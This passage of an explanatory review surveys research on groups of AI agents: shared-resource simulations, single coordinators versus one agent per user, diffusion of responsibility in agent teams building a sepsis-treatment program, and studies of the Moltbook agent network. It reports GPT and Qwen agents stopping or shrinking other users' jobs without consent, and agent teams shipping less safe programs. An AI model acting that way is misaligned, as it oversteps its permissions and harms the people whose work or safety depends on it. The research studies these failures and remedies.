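Welfare is 0% for the worst possible total and 100% for the best. Small groups do better partly because some happen to contain only collective assistants, and others copy these groups because they do well. If half of all users have collective assistants, a group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only collective assistants, while a group of 64 has a chance of about 1 in 18 quintillion.

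The selfish assistants did what their users had asked, so making each assistant more obedient wouldn't solve this problem. But the simulated agents can't talk, recognise one another or punish anyone, so they can't use the remedies that Ostrom's communities relied on. Willis and colleagues present their findings as a sign of risk, not a forecast. The outcome depended on how strongly users responded to differences in results, although larger groups did worse at every strength the researchers tried.

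Even a group of 64 Gemini strategies that were all collective reached only half of the possible welfare in the common pool game. Identical agents may also fail to divide up the work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) analyses nine agents that each choose between two services, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. All nine learn that the larger service has room. If they all go there, six jobs finish and the smaller service goes unused, although eight jobs could have finished. If each agent independently chose the larger service with 81% probability, the group would complete 7.29 jobs on average. To complete eight every time, the agents need roles, turns or someone to assign places, so that they act differently from one another.

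### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of serving people who share something limited. Either one agent, the coordinator, handles everyone's requests, or each person has their own agent and the agents can exchange messages. The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Researchers share an overnight computing budget. In one scenario, four users want 288 million tokens' worth of work (tokens are the units of text that a model processes) and have 100 million.
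- Programmers want their changes checked and merged before a software release, but there isn't time for all of them.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a full clinic, which then has to rebook other patients.
- Personal assistants arrange a shared meal or trip, and one user has a special request, such as paying more so that others pay less.

The figures below are for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the first two settings, they are the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. For the clinic, they are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

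| Setting | One coordinator: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | One agent per user: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Software release | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

#### Why separate agents did worse

With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. When the number of users rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. No agent took charge of deciding whose work mattered most. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with no jobs of its own, and the teams improved at every size. With instructions to put the most valuable work first, the lead's team beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users, but the coordinator had no such instructions.

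Some agents competed by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. The GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so a rising total score doesn't rule out that one person's agent is cancelling another person's work.

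Messages didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents without a message channel succeeded in 81% of cases, against 69.5% with one. The agents could still read one another's notes in the patient records, so they influenced each other through their surroundings, as ants do with a scent trail. Missing information wasn't the main problem for Opus 5 either. When a patient's details arrived over several calls and the patient missed the deadline, some agent had all the facts in 80% of cases but hadn't acted on them. Three instructions raised the success rate to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5:

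- Don't offer an urgent patient anything other than a same-day visit.
- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller.
- Make the booking before ending the call.

In the shared orders, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but the agent had read it in only 47 to 67% of runs. When the researchers reran the failures without changes, Opus 5 honoured the request in 45.5% of cases. Allowing only a lead to place the order barely raised this, to 47.4%. A lead helps when nobody is setting priorities, but doesn't ensure that agents read their messages. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73.1%.

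### Teams with a shared goal

Agent teams have problems even when every member works for the same user, so conflicting interests can't explain every failure. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single programming agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In the basic team, the manager divided the work into eight parts and the programmers couldn't contact each other.

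In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to $1,445. Keeping the average within $1,000 allowed for treating at most 14 patients, half the number with sepsis.

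The researchers measured how the agents resolved the conflict. With the Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

A second task produced a different ranking. The agents built a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, with goals for attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. About half of the articles were false, so any list of 50 had to include several of those, and no program could fully meet the safety goal. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A developer therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from tests of the same team on another task.

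#### How responsibility diffused

Diffusion of responsibility is psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about an emergency when others are present. The equivalent in an AI team is that each programming agent finishes its own part and none checks whether the whole program is safe. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the basic team was less likely than a single agent to do each of the three.

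They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the basic team remained after accounting for these three behaviours. The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught, pooled across all five models.

| Arrangement | Advantage over the basic team | Advantage left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
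| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is good but not conclusive evidence for diffusion of responsibility. The model that read the transcripts had each run's final result, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the three behaviours explained the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7.

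#### Which remedies worked

Having the agents review each other's work, even with a focus on safety, did not reliably close the gap. Neither did making every programmer personally responsible for the safety of the whole program, or asking programmers to refer concerns to the manager. The group chat helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview somewhat, but its overall advantage was not statistically significant.

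It worked better when the manager made one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the finished program and let it change any file. This safety lead had a reason to test the whole program and the authority to fix the problems it found, whereas a reviewer could only comment on one part. When all eight had the same responsibility, each could still leave problems to the others.

Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, instead made each programmer more cautious within its own part. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. On its own, the document helped modestly and inconsistently. Only the lead and the document together reliably brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. In the news task, the combination came within a few points of the single agent for every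 model except Opus 4.6, which was still 8 points behind. The pattern was similar when Opus 4.1 wrote business proposals, where adding an ethics lead alone was enough for the team to do better than the single agent. All the models came from Anthropic, so the remedies still need testing on other developers' models.

### A coordinator or self-made rules

Abbas and colleagues conclude from earlier surveys that no way of organising agents suits every system, and these experiments support this conclusion. A coordinator can see all the requests, rank them and give identical agents different tasks. These abilities help most when the main problem is deciding what to leave undone, as with the computing budget.

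The risk of using a coordinator is that every agent depends on it. Suppose a coordinator tells the five users of the lake to take 10 tonnes each and then stops working. If 20 tonnes of fish die the next day and the users keep following the last instruction, they empty the lake in three seasons. A slow coordinator can do similar damage, as the outside authority did in the simulation by Pitt and colleagues, where it reviewed its method every 50 steps. A coordinator that is wrong or under an attacker's control can mislead every agent at once.

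Rules that the members make and enforce themselves don't depend on one agent, and the members can change them as conditions change. But voting and monitoring use up resources, and a group that monitors too much can ruin itself. Self-made rules also need members who can communicate and identify each other, which the 512 users' assistants couldn't do. Where agents belong to strangers, self-made rules may be the only option, since Paliskara and colleagues point out that a lead agent isn't always available in systems that arise on their own.

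The two approaches can support each other. In the scheme by Pitt and colleagues, members can serve as head, gatekeeper and monitor, and a full version would include rules for replacing a head that leaves or performs badly. A coordinator can also publish its priorities in advance so that the agents can continue without it. In the software-release setting, Opus 5 agents that had the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one. A priority list is safe only while it is up to date, and the same is true of a fixed catch of 10 tonnes.

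## Moltbook, an open social network of AI agents

Moltbook is a website where AI agents talk to one another and people are only supposed to read. No researcher chose the models, wrote the prompts or decided how many agents took part, as researchers did in the fishing and teamwork experiments. The site opened in late January 2026 and works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, and comment and vote on each other's posts. By 2 February the site had reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* by Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026). Republic World's *Meta Acquires AI Agent Social Network Moltbook* (2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook, announced on 10 March that it had bought the site. Moltbook's two founders joined Meta's AI research unit. Meta did not disclose the price, according to The Next Web's *Meta has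 bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* (2026).

Moltbook is still running but is much less active. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) draws on data collected up to 6 October, comprising 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 around the launch and have since fallen by more than 90%. In early October agents still wrote roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of new agents started taking part each day.

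Moltbook can show whether patterns seen in the laboratory also appear when thousands of strangers each set up an agent as they like. But researchers can't rerun the site with one thing changed, as they could in an experiment. They also mostly don't know which models the agents use, because only 1.5% of agents name their model in their profile, and they can't be sure that an agent decided to write a given post.

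### Who controls the accounts

Soon after the launch, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database. Its records linked the 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents each on average. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that one person could register agents at any speed, and that the exposed system let people post as any agent.

The sign-up figure therefore says very little about how many independent agents there were. Most of them never did anything. The 185,000 that De Marzo and colleagues saw posting or commenting over eight months are 12% of 1.5 million. They are only 7% of the 2.6 million registered agents that Li, Li and Zhou (2026) give in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* for February. (This is a different Li from the author of *The Moltbook Illusion*.)

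Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict Wiz in *Form Without Function*. They found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to agents' profiles, nearly all of them to exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of these accounts had neither a picture nor a description, and the median number of followers was zero, so one person could have opened many of them.

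### Telling agents from their owners by timing

The database shows only who could have steered the agents, so Li tried to find out who did from the times of their posts. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to other programs on the owner's computer. OpenClaw wakes each agent at regular intervals to visit Moltbook and decide whether to post. Owners may tell their agents to post at any time of day, which makes the timing irregular.

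Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4.2, 3.8 and 4 hours give a ratio of about 0.04, while gaps of 0.1, 0.3, 15 and 0.6 hours, which have the same average, give 1.6. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans.

Over the first 14 days, 15% of the agents with at least five posts were autonomous by this standard, 55% were human-influenced and 30% fell in between. The remaining 82% of all agents had posted too little to classify.

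The idea is good, but there are several reasons to treat these shares as rough:

- **Moltbook changed the schedule.** According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, on 5 February the site told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. An agent that obediently posted ten times at four-hour intervals and then 40 times at half-hour intervals would score 1.17, so Li's method would count it as human-influenced.
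- **Scripts can be irregular too.** Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running in March and found irregular timing in 99 of them. They took this as a sign of automation, because the agents acted in bursts, often with less than a second between actions.
- **Two independent checks failed.** Irregular timing was unrelated to promotional wording in an agent's posts and to the features of its owner's X account. Li argues that these signals measure different things, which is possible, but it leaves the timing measure with less support.

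Li's main evidence comes from an outage of about 44 hours that followed the security breach. When Moltbook returned on 3 February, owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall, and Li infers that agents under human control came back first. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous agents rose from 9% before the outage to 48% in the days after it, and attributes this to autonomous agents coming back first. These explanations contradict each other. Because owners had to log in every agent, the order of return may mainly reflect which owners were paying attention.

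### Which early claims survive

In the first week, journalists and AI researchers shared posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and called for the end of humanity. Li checked who first posted about each of six such themes and how common each was before and after the outage.

| Theme | Timing of the first agent to post | Fall in its share of posts after the outage |
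|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Could not be classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 1.6-fold |

Li concludes that humans were probably behind the first four. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The origin of the secret languages remains undecided.

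None of the themes started with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence because only four of the first posters could be classified. About 15% of classifiable agents counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would have a 51% chance of including no autonomous agent (0.85 to the fourth power, using the unrounded share). The falls after the outage are also ambiguous, since interest in a joke religion would probably fade within a week anyway.

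The evidence against some of the most famous examples is stronger. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. So nobody has shown that agents developed a religion or a hatred of humanity by themselves, but Li hasn't shown that people wrote all of this material. A language model can easily produce an absurd religion if its owner has given it an eccentric personality.

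Human steering is clearest in the volume of comments. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data, almost all of them on 5 February. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one operator ran them. Their share of comments then dropped to 0.5%. De Marzo and colleagues found that spam flooded 0.8% of posts over the eight months, and that those posts contained about half of all stored comments.

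### How the activity compares with human platforms

Who wrote any one post matters less for claims about the whole population. De Marzo and colleagues removed the flooded posts and compared the rest with published figures for Reddit and Twitter.

| Measurement | Moltbook | Human platform |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for comments per post (higher means fewer huge discussions) | 2.22 | 1.7 to 1.9 (Reddit) |
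| Exponent for subscribers per community | 2.40 | 1.86 (Reddit) |
| Growth of direct replies with discussion size | power of 1.03 | power of about 1 (Reddit) |
| Growth of upvotes with discussion size | power of 0.79 | power of about 1 (Reddit) |
| Slowdown in a post's comment growth with age | power of −1.23 | power of −1 (Twitter) |

On Moltbook, as on human platforms, most posts get little attention, a few get an enormous amount, and interest fades quickly. The clearest difference is in upvotes. A discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues found that neither downvotes, the author's popularity nor the age of the post explained this. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that until March the site's instructions included commenting, but not upvoting, as a step in each visit. This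 explains why upvotes are rare, but not why larger discussions have fewer upvotes per comment.

Many processes produce similar curves, though, so the curves don't imply similar behaviour. Any site that shows popular posts to more visitors will tend to have a few very popular posts, whoever the visitors are. De Marzo and colleagues found similar curves but different behaviour in the shape of discussions. On Moltbook, as on Reddit, a discussion's depth (the longest chain of replies) is inversely related to its width, relative to its size. But a Moltbook discussion with ten times as many comments is only about a quarter deeper, and the rest of the growth comes from more agents replying at the same levels.

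Four studies with different samples also found that agents rarely comment back, with only 1% to 3.3% of commenting relationships going both ways. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare this with 22% on Twitter, a figure that favours the humans because it counts follows instead of replies.

### Do the agents adapt to one another?

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for the first month and concluded that they converge on the norms of their communities and enforce them. Li, Li and Zhou found almost no adaptation in the same month, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found no enforcement of norms over 40 days. Most of the disagreement comes from the studies' different definitions. Timing doesn't explain it, because the three periods overlap almost completely.

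#### Norms

Feng and colleagues used software to group the posts within each of the 189 submolts that had at least 100 posts by similarity of meaning. They then used a language model to judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear pattern. In 69% of these submolts, at least one group did.

This shows that posts in a submolt often resemble each other, but not that agents learned to write that way from the others. One script that posts the same thing a thousand times would pass the test, and one patterned group is enough to pass it. Zerhoudi and colleagues asked whether whole communities kept to a subject and found that 92.5% covered nearly every topic. A submolt can cover that many topics and still have posts that often resemble each other.

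The evidence for enforcement comes from an unplanned event in February, when agents flooded the site with automated posts claiming units of a digital token called mbc-20. On 9 February these made up 96% of all posts. In submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood, of which 305 were complaints. Some came from submolts that the flood hadn't reached.

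Some agents evidently objected to token posts, but there were around 597,000 of these posts, nearly 2,000 for every complaint, and nothing suggests that the complaints reduced them. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for penalties rather than complaints, and found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote. Penalties were so rare that calling the complaints "enforcement" is too strong.

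#### Response to votes

Feng and colleagues also report that agents post more after a success. For each agent, they found its most upvoted post and calculated the share of its posts that came afterwards. They counted a share above half as a response to the reward.

This measure can be misleading. Suppose an agent writes 100 posts at a steady rate and its 20th does best because the site was less crowded then. The share is 80%, even though the agent never reacted to anything. A comparison with a randomly chosen post of similar age would help rule this out.

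Li and colleagues used a better comparison, but they asked a different question, whether votes change what agents write about. They split each agent's posts into successive blocks of ten and found that the next block was no closer in meaning to the three most successful posts of the previous block than to the three least successful. The result looked the same when they shuffled the scores at random. They ran a similar test on comments, comparing an agent's 20 posts before it commented on a post with the 20 after. The later posts were no closer to the post it had commented on than to another post from the same day.

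The two studies don't strictly conflict, because an agent could post more after a success without changing what it posts about. The null result is more reliable, but it applies only to very active agents, and averaging over 20 posts could hide a brief influence.

#### The instructions that every agent downloads

Agents may not have adapted because feedback on their posts never reached them. At each visit, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for looking at replies to the agent's own posts. In the naming game, by contrast, every prompt included the results of the agent's last five games.

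Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of the instructions from a web archive and compared the site before and after each change.

| Date | Change in the instructions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Visit every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | Actions per new agent on its first day fell from 33 to 4 |
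| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main submolt | Such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled |
| About 1 March | Reply to others first; don't post just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

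There was no comparison group, and other things changed in the same weeks, such as the token flood, so some of these effects may be smaller than they look. The fall on 8 February is the most convincing because it was abrupt and affected exactly the agents and actions that the new limits covered.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow explicit steps and limits but mostly ignore general advice, such as "upvote good posts". Even an explicit step can have little effect. After the checklist told agents to put replies first, the share of discussions that the post's author joined stayed at 13%, though the data ended a few days later.

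Moltbook is therefore less decentralised than it looks. The agents choose their own words, but one company can change when they all visit and what they do there, much as a single grid rule once set the frequency at which German solar inverters disconnected. Some behaviour on the site that looks emergent comes from a shared instruction.

### Removing the most connected agents

In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) tested how much Moltbook depends on a few agents. They built a network from 1.5 million comments, linking each commenter to the post's author, and removed agents step by step. The table shows the size of the largest connected group after the removals, relative to its original size.

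| Agents removed | At random | Those with the most commenters first | Those that commented on the most others first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing 20% of the agents at random leaves almost all of the other 80% connected. But removing the 1% that commented most widely, about 400 agents, cuts off another quarter of the network. Popular authors matter less than busy commenters for keeping the network connected. Sodano and colleagues also found a dense core of 343 agents, each linked to at least 102 others in the core.

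Whether this makes Moltbook fragile depends on who the busy commenters are. The median agent wrote one comment, while the most active wrote 120,969 and looks like a spam program. Sodano and colleagues mention no spam filter. If an agent's only link to the rest of the network is a comment from a spammer, removing the spammer disconnects that agent in the network analysis, but the agent loses nothing.

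The test also assumes that nothing replaces the lost links, but on the real site the feed connects agents. Li found that 86% of first contacts between two agents began when one commented on a new post with few votes. The four accounts that had written a third of the comments in Li's data stopped after 5 February, and the site continued.

Li, Li and Zhou found no lasting influencers, while Sodano and colleagues found a core of 343 agents. Both findings could be true, because Li, Li and Zhou identified the most influential agents separately for each day, and these changed, whereas Sodano and colleagues combined all the days. If a different five agents dominated on each of 20 days, the combined network would have 100 hubs, none of which lasted more than a day.

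De Marzo and colleagues worry that a false claim could persist indefinitely on a network with such hubs, as a disease can in epidemic models. This assumes that agents pass on the claims they encounter. But the tests of adaptation suggest that commenting on a post usually doesn't change an agent's later posts, so claims may spread much less easily than the links imply.

### Agents that leave, and patterns that stay

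Most agents left almost immediately. Price and colleagues found that in the first 12 days, the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was two and a half minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only agents with at least five actions, and 92.7% of these had stopped by the end of the 40 days. They treated an agent as stopped after two days of silence, which also catches agents that post once a week, but the later decline in weekly activity suggests that most had left. Of 629 regular, apparently autonomous agents that Li identified early on, 75% posted nothing in the period that followed.

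Some patterns on Moltbook persisted after the launch. De Marzo and colleagues took the posts written on the 15th of each month from February to August and found that interest faded along almost the same curve every time. Upvotes also continued to grow more slowly than comments. Other patterns appeared only around the launch. In the first weeks, the number of comments per post followed a clean power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes a discussion rarer by the same factor. Later, the largest discussions became rarer than that law predicts, and the distribution of discussion depth changed from one peak to two.

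This is good evidence that the surviving patterns don't depend on particular agents, but weaker evidence that a community of agents can pass anything on to newcomers. In the theory of device networks, new members replace those that leave, but hardly any agents have joined Moltbook since the spring, so the later data come mostly from a shrinking group. The feed and the voting system also stayed broadly the same throughout, and they could produce the same curves with different agents. A stronger test would be to find a submolt whose members had all been replaced and check whether the new ones still wrote in its old style, which none of these studies did.
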